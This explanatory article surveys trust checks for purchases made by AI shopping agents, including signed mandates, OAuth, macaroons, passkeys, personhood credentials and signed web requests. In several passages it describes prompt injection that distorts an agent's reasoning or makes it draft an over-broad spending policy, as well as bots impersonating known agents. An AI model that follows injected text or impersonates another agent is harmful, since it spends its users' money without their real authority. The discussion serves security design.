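# Trust layers for agent-to-agent commerce: verifying delegation, intent and continuity

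## What must be verified when one agent buys from another

In agent-to-agent commerce, software acts for the buyer, and often for the seller too, and completes a purchase without a person approving each step. An agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. According to *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026), a human used to read the pages and confirm each step, but now software may summarise a shop's policies, request changes to an order and act under authority that someone gave it earlier.

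A shop or bank that receives such an order needs grounds for accepting it. A trust layer is the set of shared checks and records that provide those grounds. Mastercard's May 2026 report *The race for intent, consent* places this layer between the user's intent and the payment, where someone must decide which actions may go ahead.

### One purchase and its parties

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification for recording what a person has allowed an agent to do, illustrates the problem with a tennis player. She asks an agent to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a shop called Tennis Warehouse. Suppose she then leaves the conversation. Her shopping agent searches the stock, deals with a merchant agent that answers for the shop, fills a cart and arranges payment, and her bank pays. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which sets out Google's open rules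 for payments by agents, divides the work among more parties than a shopper would notice:

| Party | Part in the racket purchase | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| The player (principal) | Sets the task and approves the limits | Her own wishes, the agent's messages, the approval screen |
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods and assembles the cart | The conversation, the shop's offers, the cart; not the sensitive card data |
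| Merchant, sometimes behind a merchant agent | Prices the cart and fulfils the order | The cart and the limits that apply to it; not the conversation |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Releases a payment token for this purchase | The amount, the payee, the card and a reference to the cart |
| Merchant's payment processor | Collects the money for the shop | The token and the payment authorisation |
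| Card network and issuing bank | Approve and carry out the payment | The amount, the payee and a reference to the cart |

One company may fill several of these roles. The division protects privacy, since the bank does not need to know the racket's colour and the shop does not need to see the player's conversation. But it also means that the parties who can refuse the sale can compare the purchase only with the record they receive, not with the player's own words. This record, which AP2 and Mastercard call a mandate, is signed and machine-readable and sets out what an agent may buy or pay.

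The player's side also has to check the seller. Under AP2 the merchant must sign the cart, which commits the shop to those goods at that price even if a language model conducted the conversation. However, *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) observes that neither AP2 nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, specifies whether the product that arrives corresponds to the one on offer.

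### Why ordinary payment checks fall short

Until recently, merchants could assume that a person had placed the order. According to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), remarks prepared for Nordic merchants, they only had to check whether the customer was who they claimed to be and whether the card was theirs. When the tennis player's agent places an order while she is away from her screen, nobody is there to answer a security question or notice an odd total.

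Fraud systems have also assumed that an order comes from the customer's own phone or laptop and that the customer does the typing and scrolling. An agent breaks both assumptions. The Paypers' *Sardine launches Know Your Human protocol for AI agents* reports a claim by Sardine, a company that sells fraud detection, that most agent-led shopping takes place in cloud browsers running on remote computers. The order comes from a data-centre address with a browser label associated with automation, and the browsing looks like a bot's, so the merchant's fraud system declines a genuine customer. Sardine sells a remedy, and the size of the problem is its own claim, but the mechanism is clear. The fraud system's signals describe the machine running the browser, which no longer belongs to the buyer.

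When a customer taps a card, enters a PIN or presses "buy", every party learns what she authorised and when. Mastercard's report argues that this is no longer true when an agent buys for her, because she approves an objective and the agent then makes a sequence of decisions under it. The player who approved "a racket and some balls" did not approve the particular racket, the particular balls or the Thursday delivery slot. The purchase can therefore differ from what she meant even when her credentials are valid.

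The simplest fix is for the agent to prepare the cart and the user to approve the purchase at checkout. According to AP2's documentation, a traditional online checkout can often handle that case. But this gives up much of the benefit of delegating. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants a pair of shoes as soon as the price falls below $100. Someone who delegates that purchase does not want to be called back to approve it. The harder problem is verifying a purchase made while the user is absent.

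### Delegation, intent and continuity

Delegation is a principal's grant of limited authority to an agent. Verifying it means confirming that a real person entitled to spend from the account made the grant, and this check typically catches stolen accounts. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a November 2026 webinar held by the identity company of that name, describes a hypothetical case. A traveller named Sarah gives her household assistant the login for her frequent-flyer account so that it can watch fares. One night the assistant redeems 120,000 miles. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or an intruder may have hijacked the account, but the airline can confirm only that somebody redeemed the miles.

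The same thing can happen to the tennis player if a thief takes over her account and tells her agent to send a $199 racket to a new address. The agent has not been replaced or altered, and it buys exactly what the thief described. Comparing the purchase with the instruction reveals nothing wrong, and neither does inspecting the agent, because the fault is that the instruction came from the thief.

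Now suppose that the account is secure and the player herself gave the order, but the agent buys a child's racket for $120. Her authority is real, the software has not changed, and the total and the shop are within her limits. The mistake shows only when the purchase is compared with her intent, meaning what she wanted from it, including what she never wrote down. Under Mastercard's draft, software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent buys, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only descriptive. AP2 permits a tighter constraint, a list of acceptable product identifiers, and the shop's code must reject a cart containing anything else. That works well if the player already knows which rackets she would accept. If she does not, her agent draws up the list, and she may approve one that includes a child's racket.

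An agent can also change while all its authorisations stay valid. The company behind the player's agent might replace the language model the day after she sets her limits, or sell the service to a new operator. If the altered agent then buys the racket she wanted at a fair price, the purchase is authorised and matches her intent, but she and the shop are relying on something that neither of them chose to trust. Under Mastercard's draft, an autonomous grant lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, which is long enough for such a change. A continuity check tests whether this is still the agent they chose to trust. It can look for an unbroken, authorised record linking the agent's present state to its earlier one (lineage continuity), or compare its present conduct with its past conduct (behavioural continuity). Providers update their models routinely, so a check that failed an agent for any change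 would be of little use.

Payments can arguably do without the continuity check. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the planting of text that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and puts the tests in ordinary code outside the language model. The stated aim is to constrain agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy". If the limits hold, a changed agent can do no more financial harm than the mandate permits. This argument is persuasive for one racket under $300. It is less persuasive for a mandate that allows a purchase every month for a year, because an agent that has become careless can waste money twelve times without breaching a limit.

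Industry lists of requirements only partly match these three checks. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, names verifiable identity, a defined scope of authorisation, and accountability with a power to revoke. His list covers delegation thoroughly, but it covers intent only to the extent that someone has turned it into limits. His identity requirement includes proof of what the agent is and who deployed it. This comes close to continuity, but the proof goes out of date when the model changes unless someone renews it.

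### Identity, authorisation, intent and trustworthiness

Identity, authorisation, intent and trustworthiness are separate properties, and much confusion in this field comes from treating them as one. Identity is who is acting, and the racket purchase involves at least two identities, the player's and the agent's. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, an individual internet draft without official standing, adds that two copies of the same agent running at once need distinct identities. Authorisation is what the agent is permitted to do, such as spend a certain amount at a certain shop. Intent is what the player wants. Trustworthiness is whether the agent chooses competently and honestly for the person it serves.

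Sharif defines trust as a policy decision by one party to accept the claims or actions of another. A shop can decide badly, by accepting an agent that does not deserve trust or turning away one that does.

Any of these properties can be present without the others. *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov raised one such case at the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference. An agent has authenticated with a valid passkey, the cryptographic replacement for a password, but nobody has verified its specific intent. The identity check does not show whether the player wanted the racket.

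Product literature tends to blur the differences between these checks. Help Net Security's *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions* (2026) announces a service that, according to its maker, recognises the agent, confirms that a real person authorised the action and checks the agent's permissions, all "in a single flow". It also gives each agent a trust score. Combining the checks may be convenient for a merchant, but the results still mean different things. A trust score estimates risk and confers no permission. The service asks for a selfie when a request exceeds a mandate or a risk threshold. A successful selfie shows that the right person is at the camera, but she may still be approving the wrong item.

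"Intent" is the most loosely used of these terms. *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), another individual internet draft, proposes an "intent chain" in which each agent signs hashes of the input it received and the output it produced. That would be useful evidence of how content changed as it passed through several agents, but it does not record what anyone wanted. Even the title of Mastercard's specification overstates what the specification provides. The text describes evidence that an agent acted within the scope a user delegated, which is authorisation as the term is used here.

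### Hashes, keys, signatures and credentials

Most of the proposed checks use a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short, fixed-length value calculated from any piece of data by a public method. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. For a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash. Sharif points out that a file's hash is evidence of its contents no matter who computed it. AP2 uses this to link a payment to a purchase. The payment mandate contains a hash of the shop's signed cart, so an investigator with both can confirm that the payment was for that cart, while the bank need not see that the item was a racket.

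If the shop hashed only the cart, anyone with its catalogue could compute the hash of every likely cart and look for a match. AP2 guards against this by requiring the shop to add unpredictable data before hashing.

A public key is mathematically linked to a private key, which its owner keeps secret. The owner can give the public key to anyone who may need it, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. To sign a message *m*, the owner's device combines it with the private key *sk* to produce a digital signature, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). A verifier, meaning any party that checks a credential or mandate before acting on it, then runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) with the public key *pk*. The test succeeds only if the message is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. According to PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, a press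 release from the identity firm Proof, the signature no longer validates if an agent alters the amount or the recipient after the person has signed.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message. It does not show whether she read it, whether the racket suits an adult, or what kind of thing used the key. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), also an individual internet draft, points out that for agents, possession of a key shows that some party controls a secret, but not which program is running or whether it behaves as its principal authorised. An operator who swaps the model and keeps the key will still produce valid signatures. A copied mandate also carries the same valid signature as the original, so designers add expiry times and references to a particular cart to prevent replay, the use of a valid authorisation again or for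 a transaction it was not meant for.

A verifiable credential is a statement that connects a key to a person or a fact, signed by an issuer in a form that software can check. In Mastercard's scheme, a credential provider signs a statement that includes the public key of the player's device. Her device signs her limits together with the agent's public key, and the agent signs the final purchase. A verifier can follow the signatures back from the racket purchase to the credential provider. The signatures do not prove that the provider identified the right person, so the verifier must decide that separately.

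Credentials can also keep details private through selective disclosure. The issuer signs a list of hashes, one for each field the holder may want to conceal. The holder reveals only some fields, and the verifier recomputes their hashes and checks that they are in the signed list. According to an article on the FIDO Alliance's site, Mastercard's version gives each party the minimum data it needs, and no single participant sees the full record.

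### Who is building the checks

Mastercard maintains its specification as an open draft. Its design draws on standards from the FIDO Alliance, the card-technology body EMVCo, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium. Visa, the other large card network in this field, has announced live transactions by agents. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups are due to continue standardising it. OpenAI and Stripe's protocol covers checkout, and the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google also backs, gives agents, businesses and payment providers a common way to interact. The IETF also hosts drafts that anyone may submit, so a document on its site may be one person's proposal.

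Governments are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper in February 2026 and, as Biometric Update reports, received around 650 emailed responses. The institute is first looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing the delegation. It has already seen people share too many of their credentials with their agents.

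Identity firms such as Proof, Indicio and Shufti sell ways to tie an agent to a verified person. Indicio argues that agentic commerce needs an identity layer rather than another payment protocol. It has a commercial interest in that claim, but Sarah's missing miles lend it some support. Researchers have examined what the protocols leave out. Debi and colleagues attacked AP2 and found that prompt injection can distort an agent's reasoning before anyone signs. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* proposes a design for the internal decisions a merchant must make when an agent asks it to change an order or take a payment.

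## Up to mid-2025: delegating authority to software and tying it to a person

Software acted for people on the web long before shopping agents did. Budgeting sites read bank statements, calendar services collected flight bookings, and subscription businesses charged customers' saved cards. These services needed only part of a customer's authority, and each payment had to be traceable to someone who had agreed to it. The agent protocols of 2025 and 2026 reuse many of the methods that engineers developed to meet these needs, and they have several of the same gaps.

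### From passwords to scoped tokens

The crudest way to delegate is to hand over a password. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) noted in *Macaroons* that many people had reluctantly done so, for example to let LinkedIn fill an address book or Mint collect their financial data. A program that logs in with the tennis player's password can do whatever she can do, including changing the delivery address. The shop cannot tell the program's visits from hers. To stop the program, she must change her password, which also cuts off every other program she gave it to.

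OAuth 2.0, which the IETF published in 2012, replaces the password with a token, a piece of data that represents a limited permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that wants to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. Typically, the service sends her to the airline's own site, where she signs in and sees what the service is requesting. If she agrees, the airline's authorisation server issues a token, and the calendar service presents it with each request without ever seeing her password. The token has a scope, such as reading itineraries, and usually an expiry time, and the airline can cancel it without touching her account. It also works while she is offline, which was a key requirement for OAuth.

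However, a scope can express only the permissions that a service has defined. A shop might offer "view orders" and "place orders", but the player cannot ask for "one racket and some balls for under $300" unless the shop has built that option. Most OAuth tokens are also bearer tokens, so anyone with a copy can use them. A program with a broad token cannot make a narrower one for a helper, so it has to relay the helper's requests itself or go back to the issuing service for a new token.

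### Macaroons

Birgisson and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed the macaroon, a token whose holder can narrow its authority without asking anyone. Macaroons follow the rule of attenuation, which lets a holder narrow authority when passing it on but never widen it. They enforce this rule with HMAC, a keyed hash. Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, but computing HMAC(*key*, *message*) requires a secret key, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from the result.

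Suppose the tennis shop issues macaroons. It picks a random identifier, *id*, and a secret root key, *k*, which it keeps to itself. It then computes a signature:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

The player's device receives *id* and *s*₀, which together allow orders on her account without further limits. Before involving the agent, the device adds a restriction (the paper's word is "caveat"), *c*₁ = "total at most $300", using the old signature as the key for the new one:

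*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

The agent gets *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. If it asks a second program to find the balls, it can add *c*₂ = "balls only", compute *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂) and pass on the result. It can do this without contacting the shop or the player.

When an order arrives, the shop starts from *k*, recomputes the chain through every listed restriction and compares the result with the signature it received. It then tests each restriction against the order. The ball-finding program could delete "balls only" from its copy, but the shorter list needs the signature *s*₁. The program has only *s*₂, and recovering *s*₁ from it would mean inverting HMAC. The program could add "total at most $500", but this wouldn't raise its limit, because every restriction must hold and the $300 limit is still in the list.

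This protection works only against a holder who never had the earlier signature. The shopping agent still has *s*₁ after passing on *s*₂, so its authority doesn't narrow. If the player's device gave the agent *s*₀ by mistake, the agent could bypass the $300 limit. The shop's software must also be able to test each restriction. In the paper's worked example, a storage service limits access to blocks 100 to 500 and then to reading only.

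A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another party. Suppose the player's device adds a restriction that her bank must confirm she has not cancelled the errand. The device creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the restriction. One copy comes with the condition to check, and only the bank can read it. The shop can decrypt the other using the signature chain. The agent takes the restriction to the bank, and if the condition holds, the bank uses the new key to make a small second macaroon, which may be valid for only seconds. The agent's software binds this proof to the main macaroon before sending both to the shop, so that a fraudulent site that receives the proof cannot reuse it elsewhere. The shop needs no direct relationship with the bank.

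*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for macaroons and studies several constructions. Birgisson and colleagues credit López-Alt's proofs with showing that the encryption inside these third-party restrictions must also detect tampering.

The main weakness of macaroons for card purchases is that only the issuing service can check them. Checking requires *k*, and anyone who has *k* can rewrite the restrictions. The shop therefore cannot let the player's bank verify her limits without also letting the bank forge them. The paper outlines a public-key version that avoids this, and the signed mandates introduced from September 2025 also rely on public keys. Macaroons never became common. In a slide presentation, Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, and describes the software library used in place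 of one as quirky and not widely liked. He also shows that macaroons can carry ordinary OAuth limits, such as an added expiry date that takes effect only if it is earlier than the existing one.

### A record of who acts for whom

A shop that accepts a token may also want to know which program is using it. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the IETF standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates a user receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from her, whereas a program with delegated authority keeps its own identity and has a token showing that it is acting for her.

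To order the racket, the shopping agent would send an authorisation server one token representing the player and another representing itself, and ask for a new token that works only at the tennis shop and only for orders. The server would check both tokens. The player's may include a "may_act" entry naming the agent as allowed to act for her. The server would then issue a token with the player as its subject and the agent in an "act" entry. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts a minute. If the agent sends no token of its own, the server can grant only impersonation, and the shop will see the order as coming from the player.

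When one program passes the work to another, the next exchange nests the old "act" entry inside a new one, so the token keeps a history of everyone who has acted. But the standard requires the shop to base its access decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so a shop that distrusts an agent in the middle of the chain can see that the agent was involved but must not consider this when deciding on access.

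Token exchange also gives a weaker guarantee of attenuation than macaroons do. A program may ask for a narrower token, but the server's policy determines whether it gets one, and the shop has no mathematical proof that the new token grants no more authority than the old one. Cancelling a token doesn't normally cancel others obtained from it, although an implementation can add this. If the player withdraws her permission, a thirty-day token might therefore remain usable long after a one-minute token would have expired.

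The standard was not written with language-model agents in mind. McGuinness (2026) argues in an individual internet draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications do not represent actors consistently across token formats or classify them by entity type. A shop that finds "act" in a token may therefore be unable to tell whether a language model or an ordinary server is placing the order.

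### Cards, passkeys and the buyer's presence

The oldest check on an online card purchase is to have the buyer enter the card's number, expiry date and security code. This shows that somebody knows what is printed on the card. Card companies added stronger checks, each based on its own assumption about where the cardholder would be.

Visa introduced 3-D Secure in the early 2000s, and EMVCo now maintains it. At checkout, the merchant's system sends details of the order and the buyer's device to the bank that issued the card. If the bank judges the risk to be low, it may approve without asking the cardholder anything. Otherwise it challenges the cardholder, usually with a one-time code or a prompt in the bank's app. It then returns a cryptographic value that the merchant includes in the payment request. European Union rules generally require this authentication to be specific to the amount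 and the payee, so a code for a $199 racket should not work for a $900 bicycle.

A 3-D Secure challenge is good evidence that the bank reached its own customer, but she has to be available to answer it. Newer versions let the bank contact her on her phone when she is not at the checkout, which helps only if she notices. The bank decides whether to skip the challenge partly by looking at details of the customer's device. An agent shopping from a remote computer changes those details, so it is likely to trigger more challenges, which it cannot answer.

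Stored cards are the closest precedent for buying in someone's absence. A customer who signs up for a subscription is present once, to agree to later charges. The merchant marks each later charge as merchant-initiated and links it to the original agreement. This works because the customer has already chosen the merchant, which is also the party that takes the money. With a shopping agent, the customer chooses the agent, and the agent then finds a merchant. Stored cards are also used for "buy" buttons in online shops. An agent logged in to a customer's account can press the button, and the shop will record the customer as the buyer.

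Passkeys are designed for a user who is at her device. When she registers with a site, her device creates a key pair for that site alone. At each later sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it after she unlocks it with a face, fingerprint or PIN. The browser includes the site's address in the signed data, so a fake shop cannot use the signature at the real one. The signature shows that somebody who could unlock the device was there at that moment, but this could be a husband whose fingerprint is on his wife's phone. The signed data in an ordinary passkey sign-in does not include purchase details, although a web specification called Secure Payment Confirmation adds the amount and the payee. An agent on a remote computer cannot unlock the user's device, so it needs either the user to do so or a key of its own.

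Software can bypass all these checks if someone gives it the card. South and colleagues discuss a user who puts card details into an agent's instructions along with a budget. The budget then holds only if the model follows it, even when someone tries to manipulate the model into ignoring it. The paper recommends instead that the agent authenticate to a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces a spending limit.

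### Identifying the agent

Before mid-2025, researchers had already proposed additions to this system for AI agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on the software. It proposed giving each instance of an AI system, defined roughly as one user's session, an identifier together with attributes such as the deployer's name, safety documents and past incidents. The paper compared this to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance record. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one. A user account or service access key does not distinguish between such sessions, and anyone can copy a system's name into a request.

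To rely on such an ID, a shop needs assurance that nobody altered it on the way, that its claimed author wrote it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures cover the first two, and Chan and colleagues suggested adapting standards that bind provenance information to content for the third. The shop must also trust the author, and no signature can show that the author is trustworthy. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, and thought financial transactions were among the settings where IDs seemed most warranted. A payment interface might, for example, admit agents without an ID but limit how often they can use it.

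An agent ID does not show that a person authorised anything. It can include the user's identity, but Chan and colleagues thought this might be appropriate only when the stakes are high. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still left open when an ID should point to a user, and also asked how to stop attackers from using IDs to target particular agents and their users.

### Showing that a person stands behind the agent

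*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing which one. It relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer, perhaps a government that already gives out tax numbers, checks that an applicant is a person who has not had a credential from it before. The holder can then show a website that she has a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved.

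The design has two basic requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can link a person's activity across sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their records. A person has a different pseudonym on each site. With several issuers, a person could hold a few credentials but not thousands.

Adler and colleagues also applied personhood credentials to AI assistants. In one scenario, a marketplace for second-hand goods notices assistants that claim to represent users who may not exist. The marketplace can use the credentials to require a person behind each assistant, and it can suspend that person's credential if the assistant causes harm and the person fails to deal with it. It can also detect when several supposedly independent bidders belong to one person. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that some sites will need to know the principal's identity, which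 the credential deliberately hides.

This is a serious limitation in a card purchase. The thief who takes over the tennis player's account is a real person and may have a valid personhood credential. A shop that checks only whether the agent acts for a real person will accept the order.

### Tying the agent to a particular person

South, who also contributed to the personhood paper, and colleagues proposed connecting the two sides. They wanted a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human gave it the permissions it needs. Their design uses three tokens and builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind many "sign in with" buttons:

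| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID provider, such as Google | Information about the person, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | An issuer that the service can check | The agent's identifier and, optionally, its capabilities, limitations and links to other systems |
| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | References to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, with the agent's permissions and an expiry time or a place to check for cancellation |

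The tennis player would first sign in to her OpenID provider and register the agent there, a step the agent's vendor could do in the background. She would then sign a delegation token for the racket. The agent would present the tokens to the shop, which would check that the delegation refers to a valid user and a properly issued agent identity, and that the order falls within the permissions. The hashes tie the delegation to both identities, so another agent cannot use it by swapping in its own token.

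People describe tasks in ordinary language, which South and colleagues considered too ambiguous to enforce by itself. They suggested that a language model translate the instructions into structured rules, that the user review, correct and approve them, and that conventional software then enforce them. They preferred rules about resources, such as which accounts or files the agent may use, to rules about tasks, because a system can list resources and block everything else. Those blocks stay in place even if someone tricks the agent.

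The paper presents a design with worked examples and leaves testing of the translation step to later research. It acknowledges that users may miss subtle errors in the generated rules, and that prompt injection could make the model write a broader policy than the user wanted. If the user signs such a policy, every check available to a verifier will show that the user authorised it.

### What human authorisation requires

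"Authorised by a legitimate human" combines at least four conditions. There must be a real person, she must hold the account that will pay, she must have understood what the grant allows when she agreed to it, and her authority must still be in force when the agent uses it.

| Method | Real person | Right account holder | Understood consent | Not withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | No | No, anyone may have it | No | Until someone changes the password |
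| OAuth token | Depends on the original sign-in | Depends on the original sign-in | Approval of a list of scopes | Until expiry or cancellation |
| Macaroon | Only if it requires such a proof | Only if it requires such a proof | No | Through short expiry or a fresh proof |
| Token exchange | No | Names a user, but relies on earlier checks | No | Cancellation does not pass on by default |
| 3-D Secure challenge | Strong evidence | Strong evidence, from the bank's own records | Approval, often of an amount and payee | At that moment |
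| Stored card | At sign-up | At sign-up, as far as the merchant checked | Approval of the merchant's terms | Until the customer cancels |
| Passkey | Somebody unlocked the device | Only as good as registration and account recovery | Only approval, and only if the signed data include the purchase | At that moment |
| Agent ID | No | Only if it includes a verified user | No | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, when issued | No, by design | No | No, expiry concerns only the credential |
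| South and colleagues' tokens | As good as the provider's check | As good as the provider's check | Signed approval of written limits | Until expiry, or through a cancellation check |

The column for understood consent is the weakest. Several methods record that a user approved something, and a few record what she approved, but none can show that she understood it. Asking more often may reduce understanding. South and colleagues warn of prompt fatigue, in which users who face frequent requests grant them without reading. An approval screen that displays the actual limits in plain words, such as the trusted surfaces in the later mandate protocols, makes understanding more likely, but it still records only that the user tapped to approve.

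Identifying the right account holder depends on events that may have happened months earlier. A passkey is very hard to steal remotely, but a thief who persuades a shop's support desk to reset the account can register his own passkey, and every signature he makes with it will be valid. A 3-D Secure challenge protects better against this because the bank uses contact details it holds separately from the shop, so taking over the shop account is not enough to pass the challenge.

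Birgisson and colleagues list the usual ways to withdraw authority: very short-lived credentials, restrictions that demand fresh evidence, an outside list of cancelled credentials, and credentials split into parts that the holder must collect anew. Short lifetimes are simple and work for a racket that the agent will buy this afternoon, but not for an agent waiting weeks for a pair of shoes to fall below $100. That purchase needs either a long-lived grant or a check with someone who knows whether the authority is still valid, and whoever answers such checks may learn where the agent is shopping.

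None of the four conditions would catch the child's racket, since the player really did give that order and had not taken it back.

### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed credentials

Privacy is a particular problem for the three-token design because the OpenID provider takes part in each sign-in. South and colleagues acknowledge that the provider could track a person's agents across services and build a detailed profile. Providers could issue a different pseudonym for each service, but this would add complexity. Verifiable credentials would avoid the central provider and let the holder reveal less, but OpenID Connect has better-established support for cancelling and renewing tokens. South and colleagues therefore expect combining the two to be the most practical approach.

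Personhood credentials offer stronger protection, at least for the credential itself. They do not stop a site from recognising someone by her browser, or from tricking her into uploading a passport by claiming that her credential needs renewing. An issuer that stores almost nothing about its holders will also find it harder to cancel or replace a lost credential. Adler and colleagues suggest tight expiry limits as one way to reduce the information an issuer needs, but people must then verify themselves more often.

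Those repeated checks and the need for documents would exclude some people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They say groups such as refugees and older users could struggle. They respond that services should make the credentials optional, that several issuers could accept different kinds of evidence, and that a well-designed credential might reach people whom current identity systems leave out.

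The promise that credentials will be optional is hard to reconcile with another of their arguments. They expect unverified agents to look suspicious, because an agent with a trustworthy principal has every reason to prove it. If that is right, a buyer who cannot obtain a credential will have an agent that looks suspicious, even though nobody formally required a credential. Allowing several issuers is a better answer, but only if some of them accept people without government papers.

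People can also lend their credentials to bots. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", where people pass the personhood check and then hand the account to a bot, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. They propose periodic re-authentication and limits on how many accounts one credential can open. A lender could then support only a few bots, and would risk suspension for what the bots did.

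This works well against abuse that depends on volume, such as ticket scalping or serial free trials. It does little against a single fraudulent purchase, because that takes only one borrowed credential. South and colleagues' delegation token leaves a clearer trail because it identifies the person who signed it. But someone who knowingly rents out her identity and signs whatever she receives will still pass the shop's check. The bank's comparison with its own account records is more likely to catch the fraud, unless the fraudster is also using her card.

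### Which proposals came into use

OAuth, 3-D Secure, stored cards and passkeys were all in wide use by mid-2025. Token exchange was an IETF standard, but judging by McGuinness's complaint, its record of actors needs more work before shops can depend on it for agents. Personhood systems existed on a smaller scale. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential, and note that some governments had restricted Worldcoin, a private system, over its data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions.

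The proposals written specifically for AI agents have had a more visible influence on the discussion than on commercial products. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking authority across people, organisations and agents, describes authenticated delegation and agent identifiers as recent research and lists the industry's protocols separately. AP2's mandates and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants, perform much the same tasks as the delegation token and the agent ID, but neither simply implements the research design. Sharif's 2026 draft, which gives each running copy of an agent a separate identity, is close to Chan and colleagues' idea, and it too remains a proposal.

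Personhood credentials are least suited to card payments, because a bank must know whose account to debit and these credentials are designed to conceal the holder's identity. They are more useful to a marketplace or ticket seller that wants to limit each person to one account and can leave identifying the payer to someone else.

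## 2025 to 2026: how merchants recognise an agent

Proof that a person authorised an agent does not help if the shop's website blocks the agent before reading the proof. Fraud systems can mistake a paying customer's agent for a bot, as Sardine's account of cloud browsers illustrated. *From bot to buyer*, by Visa's product chief, Forestell (2025), describes the same problem, and Visa (2025) listed it among those its new Trusted Agent Protocol was meant to solve.

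### Blocked customers and copied names

To let some agents in, a shop needs a way to recognise them. The simplest is the user-agent string, a line in each web request that gives the visiting software's name, but anybody can write any name there. A shop can also check the request's internet address, which is harder to fake, against a list published by the agent's operator. However, an agent running on the customer's own computer uses the customer's address, and an agent in the cloud uses an address that belongs to the cloud company and may have been used by others before.

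DataDome, which sells bot detection, describes a test of impersonation in *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*. It sent requests to 698,214 reachable websites under the name of ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches pages for ChatGPT, and recorded whether each site blocked the request, challenged it or let it through. The request got through on 79.7% of the sites, and 17.8% stopped it. DataDome does not explain the remaining 2.5%. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that ChatGPT-User uses, so the sites could have detected the fake by checking where the request came from. DataDome gives no date for the test, but the article mentions Visa's protocol, so the article appeared in October 2025 or later.

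DataDome's test does not fully support its conclusion that nearly 80% of websites cannot tell a real AI agent from an impostor. A site that lets anyone read its pages would have admitted the fake agent without trying to identify it. DataDome does not report sending the same request under an unknown name, so it is unclear whether the ChatGPT name helped. It also does not report trying to log in or buy something, when a shop might check more carefully.

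There is better evidence that impostors send requests under the names of known agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility* reports that DataDome counted 16.4 million fraudulent requests in the name of a Meta agent and 7.9 million in ChatGPT's. In one case that DataDome investigated, an apparent surge of shoppers from ChatGPT was software copying product pages, and one session opened 109 of them in five seconds.

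### A signed web request

Web Bot Auth, a proposal that began at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, replaces the copied name with a digital signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a standard the IETF published in 2024 that defines how to sign chosen parts of a web request. Meunier (2025) presented the first drafts of Web Bot Auth to the IETF's HTTP group in May 2025. An IETF working group has since taken up the proposal, which gives it more standing than an individual draft, but it is not yet a standard.

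The current version is Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Suppose that the tennis player's agent wants to open a shop's page of rackets:

1. In advance, the agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a file that normally sits at a fixed location on the operator's own website.
2. The agent's software assembles the message *m* that it will sign. This must include the shop's domain name or the full address of the page, and the address of the operator's directory. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a hash that identifies the public key, and a label marking the signature as Web Bot Auth.
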